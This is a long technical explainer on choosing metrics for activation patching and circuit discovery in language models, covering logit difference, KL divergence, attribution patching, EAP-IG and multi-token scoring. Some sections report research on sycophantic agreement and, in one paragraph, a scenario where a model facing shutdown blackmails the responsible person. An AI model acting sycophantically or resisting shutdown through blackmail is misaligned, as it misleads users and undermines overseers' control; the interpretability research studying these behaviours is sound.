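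Measuring accuracy leads researchers to give all the credit to whichever component moves the correct answer into first place. None of the four patches changes accuracy on its own, because "John" stays ahead of "Mary" each time. Applying A and C together gives "Mary" a logit of 2 and "John" a logit of 1, so the model answers correctly. A researcher who added patches one by one would credit whichever of the two came second.

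For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous metrics when searching for components. Accuracy is more suitable for checking a finished circuit, where the question may be only whether the model still answers correctly.

### Peaks that depend on the metric

Measuring an effect in probability can make it look more concentrated than it is. In the worked example, adding 1 to the logit for "Mary" raises its probability by 0.055, and adding 2 raises it by 0.177, more than three times as much.

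This may help to explain a result on factual recall. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at every token of prompts about landmarks, companies and athletes. They added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
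| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token has a larger total effect than the middle tokens under probability but a smaller one under logit difference. With token replacement, its total effect is larger under both metrics, but only slightly under logit difference. Meng and colleagues, who proposed that the model recalls facts at the last token of the subject, used noise and probability. Zhang and Nanda found the same dependence on the metric with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

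Patching several layers together can exaggerate a peak further. If two patches each add 1 to the logit of "Mary", each alone raises its probability by 0.055, but together they raise it by 0.177, which is 1.6 times the sum of their separate effects. Using noise to corrupt the prompt and probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects.

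Joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the metrics and corruption methods they tried, so the metric can't be the only cause. They suggest that patching neighbouring layers together also blocks counterfactual information from passing between them, or that the layers jointly carry out a computation that none could do alone. They recommend starting with single layers.

The metric also affected how many heads they detected in other tasks. In one task, a four-layer model fills in the name of a function argument in Python documentation. With token replacement, they detected seven combinations of head and position using logit difference, three using KL divergence and two using probability.

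In the greater-than task, probability detected three of the five helpful heads that logit difference had found. KL divergence detected four of them, along with one harmful head. Earlier work using more elaborate methods had found the same four helpful heads, so a metric that detects more heads isn't necessarily better.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several metrics, since computing them takes very little computation compared with running the model. Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any one alone. When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

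The main objection to logit difference is that it depends on the chosen wrong answer. Patch C has an effect of +2 if that answer is "John", and 0 if it is any token whose logit stays the same. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a single wrong answer may mean little when several completions are plausible. They used negative log-probability in their main experiments. (A metric can also compare sets of answers, as the greater-than task requires.)

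### KL divergence as a target for the whole output

Sometimes the aim is to reproduce the model's entire prediction, not only its choice between two answers. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use KL divergence for this in ACDC, an algorithm that finds a circuit by removing edges. ACDC starts with the whole model and tries replacing the activation on each edge with a counterfactual value. If $C$ is the circuit so far, it removes edge $e$ when

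$$D_{KL}(P \parallel P_{C \setminus e}) - D_{KL}(P \parallel P_C) < \tau$$

Here $P$ is the full model's output distribution, $P_C$ is the circuit's, and $C \setminus e$ is the circuit without $e$. Raising the threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit but allows its output to differ more from the model's.

Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the simplest and most robust metric across their tasks, although it worked less well on the Python documentation task. KL divergence also doesn't require labelled right and wrong answers, so it can be used for any next-token prediction.

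Another advantage of KL divergence is that it counts a departure from the full model in either direction as an error, so it penalizes a circuit for leaving out harmful components. Suppose that a circuit leaves out a head that normally lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2. In the clean run of the worked example, the circuit then gives "Mary" a logit of 5 instead of 3. The logit difference is 167% of the full model's, so the circuit appears to do better than the model it is supposed to explain. The KL divergence between them is 0.30, while a perfect copy would score 0.

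KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose "the" accounts for half of the weight of the other tokens, and a patch lowers its logit by 2 in the counterfactual run. The logit difference doesn't change, but the KL effect is −0.14. A search guided by KL divergence may therefore keep components that have nothing to do with choosing a name. Heimersheim and Nanda raise this objection, though it applies only if the research question is narrower than the whole prediction.

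KL divergence also can't distinguish helpful from harmful components under noising. The clean run has a divergence of 0, so every patch that changes the output increases it. Raising the "Mary" logit by 2 gives 0.30, and lowering it by 2 gives 0.47. Both would count as damage, although only lowering it makes the right answer less likely.

### Attribution patching and the slope of the metric

The choice of metric matters even more when a researcher estimates patching effects from gradients. The estimate comes from moving an activation in a straight line from its clean value $m$ to its counterfactual value $m + \Delta$. Let

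$$g(\lambda) = Y(x, m + \lambda\Delta)$$

be the metric after a fraction $\lambda$ of the move. The exact noising effect is $g(1) - g(0)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

$$g(1) - g(0) = g'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}g''(0) + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $g'(0)$. By the chain rule, this term is the product of gradient and activation change given earlier. The discarded terms measure how much the slope of $g$ changes as the activation changes, which depends partly on the metric.

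The worked example shows this if we treat the logits as the patched activation and start from the counterfactual run. The slope of the logit difference is constant, so the estimate for A is exactly +2. The slope of the probability of "Mary" is $P(1-P)$, or about 0.034. For A, this gives an estimate of +0.068, when the exact effect is +0.177. For D, it gives an estimate of −0.068, which would make the probability negative, when the exact effect is −0.030.

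In a real model, the change also passes through the layers between the component and the logits, so logit difference removes only one source of error. Kramár and colleagues note that the metric's linearity might favour attribution patching.

They also describe two failures inside the model that cause attribution patching to miss important components. One is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change hardly affects that attention and the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch may still move the attention elsewhere. They address this by recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for later steps, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads together.

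The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head's direct effect is −1 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is +0.9, so the true total is −0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes −0.01, and the head looks ten times less important than it is. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, which disturbs the cancellation.

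When components are ranked by estimated effect, missing a component can be a bigger problem than a false alarm. Running exact patching on the highest-ranked candidates exposes false alarms, but a component with a low estimate may never be checked.

### A zero gradient at the clean run

With KL divergence as the metric, attribution patching from the clean run fails completely. The derivative with respect to the logit of token $t$ is

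$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_t} = P(t) - P_{cl}(t)$$

In the clean run, the two probabilities are equal for every token, so every derivative is zero. The gradients at all earlier activations are therefore also zero, and every component gets an estimated effect of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed et al., 2023) explains that the clean run is a minimum of KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero there. The paper uses task-specific metrics instead.

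The problem comes from both the starting point and the metric. In the counterfactual run, the two distributions differ, so the gradient isn't zero. The estimated KL effect of patch A from there is 1.34, reasonably close to the exact 1.21.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope over the whole move. The effect is exactly the integral of the slope, which a researcher can approximate with a few points:

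$$g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(\lambda)\,d\lambda \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g'(\lambda_j)$$

Lowering the "Mary" logit from 3 to 1 in the clean run raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.469, but the slope at the start is zero. The slope is 0.226 a quarter of the way along and 0.714 three quarters of the way along. The average of these two slopes is 0.470, very close to the actual increase.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies the idea to edges with a method called EAP-IG, which interpolates between the embeddings of the two prompts, so a few passes are enough to score every edge. This takes much less compute than interpolating each activation separately, but the average is no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of patching a particular edge.

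Researchers had already found circuits by hand for the greater-than and IOI tasks. On greater-than, EAP-IG recovered both components and edges more accurately than the single-gradient method. On IOI, the two methods were similar for edges. For components, EAP-IG was better at first but did slightly worse when the circuits had to include nearly all the known ones.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG also helps with metrics other than KL divergence. A single gradient underestimates an edge's effect whenever the metric is locally flat at the clean input, and KL divergence is the clearest case. The paper also argues for using KL divergence with EAP-IG because researchers usually judge the finished circuit by the same measure.

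That argument is sensible, but the gain doesn't appear consistently. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used EAP-IG to rank edges in GPT-2 small for ten behaviours, once by logit difference and once by KL divergence. He scored every resulting circuit with

$$f = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{cut}}$$

where $KL$ is the divergence between the circuit and the full model, and $KL_{cut}$ is the divergence with every edge replaced. The target was $f = 0.9$, using no more than 3,000 edges.

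Both rankings missed the target on a simple syllogism. Only the logit-difference ranking missed it on country capitals, and only the KL-divergence ranking missed it on Python documentation. The two rankings produced circuits of the same size on five behaviours, but on IOI the KL-divergence ranking needed 1,500 edges and the logit-difference ranking 1,000. Khadka used only 20 prompt pairs per behaviour and the reported sizes are coarse, so small differences may not mean much. Still, ranking edges by KL divergence did not reliably produce better circuits as measured by KL divergence.

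The gradient estimate may be a greater limitation than the metric. ACDC, which tests each edge with an actual patch, reached the target on IOI with 211 edges, but needed 11,918 forward passes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a larger gap in models with more than 160 million parameters, where ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy and EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%.

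This need not contradict the favourable result in the title of Syed and colleagues' paper. They assessed circuits by their overlap with ones found by hand, and a circuit can contain most of the known edges but still fail at the task because it lacks a few necessary ones.

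## Metrics for behaviours longer than one token

Many behaviours have no single right token. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with users even when they are wrong. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?", such a model might reply "Yes", "That's right" or "Sydney is indeed the capital", and an honest model has just as many ways to say that it is Canberra. Patching still needs one number for each run, and there are four main ways to get it:

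| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sets | $\sum_{t \in A} P(t) - \sum_{t \in B} P(t)$ | Which member of each set gains or loses |
| Fixed continuation | $\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Every other wording of the same reply |
| Internal direction | $w \cdot h$ | Everything after the layer where $h$ is measured |
| Graded text | The share of sampled replies that show the behaviour | Changes too small to alter a grade |

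Here $A$ is a set of tokens that fit the behaviour, $B$ is a set of tokens that don't, $y$ is a reply to the prompt $x$, $h$ is an activation, and $w$ is a direction in the same space as $h$.

### Sums over sets of answers

In the greater-than task, the prompt about a war that began in 1745 ends in "17", and any number from 46 to 99 can follow. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored GPT-2 small on such sentences by the probability difference

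$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

where $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit number $y$. The score can range from −1 to 1, and over 10,000 sentences the model averaged 0.817.

If only one valid year had counted as the right answer, the metric would also have depended on how the model divides probability among the valid years. GPT-2 small gives higher probability to years soon after the start, and the probabilities drop after 15 to 20 years, probably because it has learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last. If the chosen answer were 50, a patch that moved probability from 50 to 60 would look harmful, although both years are valid and the summed probability of the valid years would stay the same.

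However, a model that always output 99 would get a perfect score without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second metric, cutoff sharpness, which is $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. It would be zero for the model that always outputs 99, except when the start year ends in 98. GPT-2 small averaged 0.060.

When everything outside the circuit received activations from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, the probability difference fell to 0.727, about 89% of the full model's, but cutoff sharpness rose to 0.08. The circuit was therefore slightly worse than the full model at favouring valid years overall, but better at separating the years on either side of the start year.

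The tokens in a set must also be ones the model could naturally produce. GPT-2 has a single token for "1700", so it would not normally produce "17" followed by "00". Hanna and colleagues excluded such start years, along with each century's first and last usable years, so that every sentence had at least one valid and one invalid answer.

Because the metric adds up probabilities, it saturates as a single probability does. Suppose that all the probability is on two-digit years and the difference is 0.817. Adding 2 to the logits of all the valid years raises it by 0.16, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 0.67. The log-odds of the two sets avoid this:

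$$\log \sum_{t \in A} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in B} e^{z_t}$$

This changes by exactly 2 in both cases. With one token in each set, it is the ordinary logit difference.

Answer sets are harder to use for sycophancy. "Yes" and "No" are easy to classify, but "You" could begin either "You're right" or "You may be thinking of Canberra". The metric has to cover more of the reply when the first token is ambiguous.

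### The log-probability of a fixed continuation

A researcher can write a sycophantic reply and an honest one, and measure how likely the model is to produce each. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

This comparison depends on length. Suppose that the honest reply has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and the sycophantic reply has four, each with a probability of 0.6:

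| Reply | Probability of the whole text | Total log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, two tokens | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Sycophantic, four tokens | 0.13 | −2.04 | −0.51 |

The honest reply has a higher total log-probability than the other reply, but a lower mean log-probability per token. The total shows which exact text the model is more likely to write, but it favours short replies because an extra token can never raise it. The mean favours replies with predictable stretches, such as the later tokens of a long name.

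Patching measures a change in the score, so a constant penalty for length cancels out, but the size of the change can still depend on length. Suppose one reply has two tokens and another has four. If a patch lowers the log-probability of the first token by 1 and leaves the others alone, the total log-probability falls by 1 for both replies, but the mean per token falls by 0.5 for the short one and 0.25 for the long one. If a patch instead lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, the mean falls by 0.1 for both, while the total falls by 0.2 for the short reply and 0.4 for the long one. The total is therefore better for measuring a commitment made at one token, such as "Yes", and the mean is better for measuring a change in tone throughout the reply. The choice matters less when the replies are the same length. Plotting the change token by token shows whether the effect is concentrated at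 one token or spread across the reply.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, used fixed continuations to evaluate steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour. For each of three behaviours, they took 50 open-ended prompts and paired each prompt with two continuations written by GPT-4, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood that Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to each continuation.

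They reported the two changes separately. A vector meant to make the model short-sighted lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of short-sighted replies by 0.02 and that of far-sighted replies by 0.05. These figures cover the quarter of replies on which the unsteered model's preference was weakest. Subtracting the second change from the first would show a gain of 0.03, although short-sighted replies had become less likely. By contrast, one method for increasing truthfulness raised the likelihood of truthful replies by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. A vector for sycophancy changed neither by more than 0.01, despite an earlier suggestion that it might make the model less truthful.

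The drawback is that GPT-4 wrote the text being scored. Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, which Llama 2 might never write itself. If an intervention made the model agree with users in some other wording, the score could fail to reflect that. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

### Scoring only the first token

The simplest shortcut is to score only the first token. *Beyond Patching* does this for country names that are several tokens long, following the original versions of its tasks. It works if the right and wrong names start with different tokens. If both start with "South", the metric compares a logit with itself, so the difference is zero in every run.

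Multiple-choice questions seem to solve the problem by reducing a reply to one letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matches the answer that the model goes on to write. They shuffled the options of each question ten times and used a trained classifier to read the written answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the results were:

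| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

A model's first-token answers and written answers can be similarly accurate but still often disagree. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies differ by less than a point, but the answers differ on about one question in seven. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally score higher on MMLU.

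Some mismatches come from replies that open with a word like "Sure", and others from refusals. On 414 survey questions about public issues, Llama 2 7B refused up to about half the time. Comparing the logits of "A" and "B" is a poor way to measure a reply that contains neither letter. If a patch made the model answer instead of refusing but didn't change the difference between those logits, the metric would show no effect.

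Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch between the first-token answers and the written answers, but an example of the format could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

These models are old, and the mismatch shrank with size, so newer models may do better. But even a perfect match on multiple-choice questions would not show that a result carries over to ordinary conversation. For example, Pres and colleagues steered a model to accept changes to its programming. When asked to choose between two options, it authorised a more formal tone, but when asked the same question without options, it said that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

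Patching studies that score short answers are limited in what they can establish about sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time and scored them by logit difference, once for sycophancy and once for lying. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.49 to 0.93 across three models. The paper concludes that the behaviours share a circuit, but a score that compares right and wrong answers may also detect heads that help choose any answer.

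*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead measured the rate of sycophantic answers. It selected examples on which Llama 3.1 8B was always sycophantic, then patched in head outputs from prompts without the misleading opinion. Patching four heads cut the rate from 100% to 13.5%. Setting a single head to zero raised accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 44% and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6%, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patched a late layer both to suppress sycophancy and to induce it. Letting the patched model write a full reply would show whether such effects last beyond the first answer token.

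### Verbatim memorisation

Reciting a passage from the training data spans many tokens, but patching can target the point where the recitation starts. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) did this with GPT-Neo 125M in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and kept the 4,047 passages for which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model's continuation differed clearly from the original, as measured by BLEU, which scores the overlap between word sequences. At that point, the memorised token was no longer the model's top prediction.

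They built two contrast sets from these shortened prompts:

- **Memorisation decision.** The clean prompt stops just before the memorised token. In one example, it describes a South Korean fencer, the original text continues with a full stop, and the model prefers "who". The counterfactual is a similar passage that the model has not memorised, about a South Korean sprinter, after which it does predict a full stop.
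- **Branch comparison.** Both prompts start with the same shortened text. The clean one adds the memorised token, and the counterfactual adds the token that the model prefers. After "weightlifter." the model predicts "He", and after "weightlifter who" it predicts "competed".

Noising should therefore make the memorised token more likely in the first set and stop the recitation in the second.

Lasy and colleagues ranked edges with the gradient method EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. A faithfulness of 1 means that patching the circuit reproduces the whole difference between the two unpatched runs. In the table, $M$ is the logit of the memorised token and $P$ is the logit of the token that the unpatched model prefers.

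| Contrast set and direction | Loss for ranking edges | Score for the circuit | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, noising | $M - P$ | $M - P$ | 141 | 0.95 |
| Decision, noising | $M$ | $M - P$ | 332 | 0.89 |
| Decision, noising | $M - P$ | $M$ | 3,769 | 0.86 |
| Decision, noising | $M$ | $M$ | 1,923 | 0.89 |
| Decision, denoising | $M - P$ | $P$ | 5,614 | 0.93 |
| Decision, denoising | $M$ | $P$ | 1,923 | 0.94 |
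| Branch, noising | $-M$ | $M$ | 78 | 0.96 |
| Branch, noising | $-M$ | Accuracy | 14 | 0.98 |
| Branch, denoising | $-M$ | $M$ | 141 | 0.95 |
| Branch, denoising | $-M$ | Accuracy | 14 | 1.00 |

Changing only the final score from $M - P$ to $M$, with the same ranking of edges, made the circuit 27 times as large. The circuits of 141 and 332 edges contain about 0.4% and 1% of the model's edges. Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with more than 5% of the edges too noisy to test further, so the choice of score also determined which circuits they examined.

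Both small decision circuits also worked on the branch set, where noising cut accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to 13%, the same as in the counterfactual run. The branch circuits did worse on the decision set, with faithfulness of 0.41 at 14 edges, 0.59 at 78 and 0.73 at 141. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a recitation can also maintain it, but not the reverse. Circuits of equal size show the same asymmetry, so size alone doesn't explain it.

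Some of the apparent successes look more like damage. On the decision set, noising the 14-edge circuit raised $M - P$ from −1.36 to 0.98, but only because the memorised token's logit fell less than the other token's. It still dropped from 11.66 to 8.68. On passages from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, noising the same circuit cut accuracy on the memorised token from 91% to 4%, close to the target of 5%. But the model chose the alternative token only 18% of the time, compared with 82% in the counterfactual run, so it must have produced some other token on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

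The results also depended heavily on the replacement values. For the decision circuit, noising with counterfactual activations gave a logit difference of 4.1, close to the target of 4.32. Zeros gave 1.04, and means over the clean and counterfactual prompts gave 2.36 and 2.22. On the same scale as the original 0.95, the last three values are about 0.42, 0.65 and 0.63. For the branch circuit, every token accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.15%. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit depends on the specific prompt pairs, and say such failures are unsurprising because the activations are abnormal. An accuracy of 0% could be mistaken for perfect suppression, since noising is supposed to lower accuracy on the memorised token.

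The prompt pairs also leave it unclear whether the circuits are involved in recall. The counterfactual in the decision set is an unmemorised sentence that calls for the same token, so the circuit may just carry whatever makes a full stop likely. In the branch set, ordinary grammar is enough to predict "He" after a full stop and "competed" after "who", so 14 edges might do little more than pass on the last token. The near-zero scores of random edge sets don't rule out either explanation. A more direct test would let the patched model write the next 50 tokens and count how many match the original passage.

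### Directions inside the model

A metric can also be computed from the model's internals. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the attention from a name mover head to the indirect object, the activation of an important neuron or feature, or the projection of an activation onto a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). For sycophancy, the probe would learn to distinguish activations in runs where the model accepts a mistake from activations in runs where it corrects one. The score is $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the direction given by the probe's weights and $h$ is the activation.

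This metric takes one forward pass and doesn't depend on the length or wording of the reply. It is also linear in $h$, which suits gradient-based estimates. But the measured effect of components after the point of measurement is always zero, and the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies sycophancy, such as the presence of an opinion in the prompt. Prompts in which the user's opinion is correct can help to distinguish sycophancy from what accompanies it.

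Even an accurate probe may measure a direction that later layers hardly use. Suppose that $h$ has two coordinates, the probe measures the first, and the model's tendency to agree is $0.2h_1 + h_2$. A patch that adds 2 to $h_1$ raises the probe's score by 2 but the tendency by only 0.4, while one that adds 2 to $h_2$ raises the tendency by 2 and leaves the probe's score unchanged. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* similarly found a correlation of only 0.41 to 0.61 between how much each head's activation differed between conditions and the effect of patching that head.

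### Grading sampled text

The most direct method is to let the patched model write a reply and have a person, a classifier or another language model judge it. This counts the behaviour however it is worded, and the grader can also flag nonsense.

A single reply is a poor measure because models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. In one test by Pres and colleagues, a prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year. Steering moved "immediate" from outside the model's top ten candidates for the deciding token to a probability of 0.39, equal to that of "latter". The steered model's reply was still to wait, so the reply alone made the steering look like a failure. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness but, like accuracy, turns a near-tie into a definite answer.

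Repeated sampling estimates how often the behaviour occurs. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error over $n$ independent replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 replies and a rate near 50%, the standard error of the rate is 5 percentage points. A patching effect is the difference between two such rates, one from the patched model and one from the unpatched model, so its 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 770 replies from each model.

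Grading errors shrink the measured effect. If a grader recognises the behaviour with probability $a$ when it is present and wrongly reports it with probability $b$ when it is absent, the measured effect is $(a - b)$ times the true one. A grader that is right 72% of the time on both kinds of reply would report a 20-point drop as about 9 points. Taking more samples doesn't correct this. When Wang, Ma and colleagues sorted written answers to the survey questions, a general model with four examples in its prompt was 72% accurate, and a model they had trained on 1,000 labelled replies was 99% accurate. A patch may also change the style of the replies, which can change the grader's error rate, so researchers should check the grader on patched text too.

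### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a small early change can change the course of the reasoning. One way to avoid generating the rest is to interrupt the model partway and measure its answer there. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) does something similar for sycophancy, comparing the logits of the honest and sycophantic answers at ten intervals along the reasoning.

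Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared forced answers with resampling in a 14-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. For every sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model writes a new sentence $T_i$. The importance of the sentence is

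$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays and $A'$ the answer when the model replaces it. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning, since a paraphrase wouldn't show what the sentence contributes.

Forced answers gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave the most weight to sentences that make or reconsider a plan. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. The rise did not appear with forced answers because the model had not yet done the calculation that leads to the correct answer, 19.

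In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a scenario in which a model finds out that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. They drew 100 continuations per sentence and had a language model sort the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. A model often repeats a deleted idea later, much as backup heads compensate for a missing component, so they resampled until the idea no longer reappeared and measured importance only on those continuations. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, because the text may not reflect what happens inside the model. Selecting continuations where an idea never returns could also favour continuations that differ in other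 ways.

They also found that text from elsewhere is a weak intervention. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or contexts, had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 24% to 28% of blackmail cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model had generated at that point. A score based on GPT-4's continuations may have a related weakness, because it also relies on text that the model being studied might not produce.

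One of their experiments resembles activation patching but transfers text instead of activations. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first $i$ sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 endings. The hinted answer usually became steadily more common as $i$ grew, and no single sentence was decisive. A metric applied only to the first token or the last sentence would miss most of this gradual effect.

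Studies that patch activations in reasoning models often still compare output distributions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched activations at two groups of tokens and recovered 16% of the KL divergence in one model and 19% in another. The prompts differed in length, so the paper matched activations by position in the response. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserted activations from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, on 32 word problems. Activations from a different problem also brought the output closer to that of the reasoning run, though by less. The paper suggests that some reasoning patterns are reusable. But the patch may also have made the output resemble reasoned answers in format or wording, and a measure of the whole distribution can't distinguish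 this from better reasoning.

Resampling would help tell these apart, but it takes a lot of compute. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a typical continuation runs for half the length of the chain, 100 continuations per sentence come to about 30 million tokens for one chain and 600 million for all 20. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this total by leaving out sentences after the answer had settled.

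Patching every component this way would require even more tokens. The same model has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, so sampling 100 full responses for each of its 1,920 heads would take about 800 million tokens for a single prompt. A one-token metric needs only 1,920 forward passes. Researchers can use it to choose 20 heads and then sample responses for those alone, which takes about 8 million tokens. However, they will miss any head that changes the reasoning without affecting the first token.

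## Averaging effects over many prompts

All the metrics so far give one number for each pair of prompts, but a paper usually reports one number for a whole dataset. If noising a head has effects of −3, −1 and −2 on three pairs, the mean is −2. Averaging gets harder when researchers divide each score by something that also varies between prompts, or when the model handles some prompts differently from others.

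### Ratio of means or mean of ratios

Faithfulness in the IOI task is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Suppose that a circuit has these scores on three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 500% |
| Mean | 2.73 | 2.33 | 217% |

Averaging the logit differences first and then dividing gives 2.33/2.73, or 85%, so the circuit is slightly weaker than the model by this measure. Dividing first and then averaging gives 217%, which would make it more than twice as strong.

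With $F_i$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $C_i$ for the circuit's, the ratio of means is also an average of the individual ratios, but a weighted one:

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i F_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{C_i}{F_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}$$

Prompts 1 and 2 each get a weight of 49%, and prompt 3 gets 2%. The mean of ratios instead gives each prompt a third, which lets prompt 3 dominate the result although it barely elicits the behaviour. Its logit difference of 0.2 makes the right name only 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one. Measured in logits, the circuit is actually closest to the model on prompt 3, with a gap of 0.8 compared with 1 on the others.

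If the full model slightly prefers the wrong name on prompt 3, with a logit difference of −0.2, that prompt's ratio becomes −500% and the mean of ratios falls to −117%, while the ratio of means is 90%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts 640 such prompts among 60,000 IOI prompts. Keeping only prompts the model gets right removes the negative denominators but leaves the small positive ones.

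A researcher might still want to weight every prompt equally, to find out how well the circuit does on a typical prompt. The median ratio is better for that. Here it is 75%, and it would stay the same if the third ratio were 50,000%.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means for their IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues calculated the mean of ratios instead, the percentages were substantially higher. With either calculation, the circuit scored higher on BABA prompts, which name the indirect object (A) second, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", than on ABBA prompts, which name it first. A dataset with a larger share of BABA prompts would therefore make the same circuit look more faithful.

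### Spread between prompts

The scores also varied widely within each order. Miller and colleagues found interquartile ranges of up to 50 percentage points. On a few prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 would score 20,000% on a prompt where the full model's logit difference is 0.01.

An average can hide this spread completely. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 0 on one and 6 on the other. Faithfulness is 100% whether we average the two per-prompt ratios or take the ratio of the average logit differences, yet the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit with such varied scores results partly from balancing very high scores against very low ones, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

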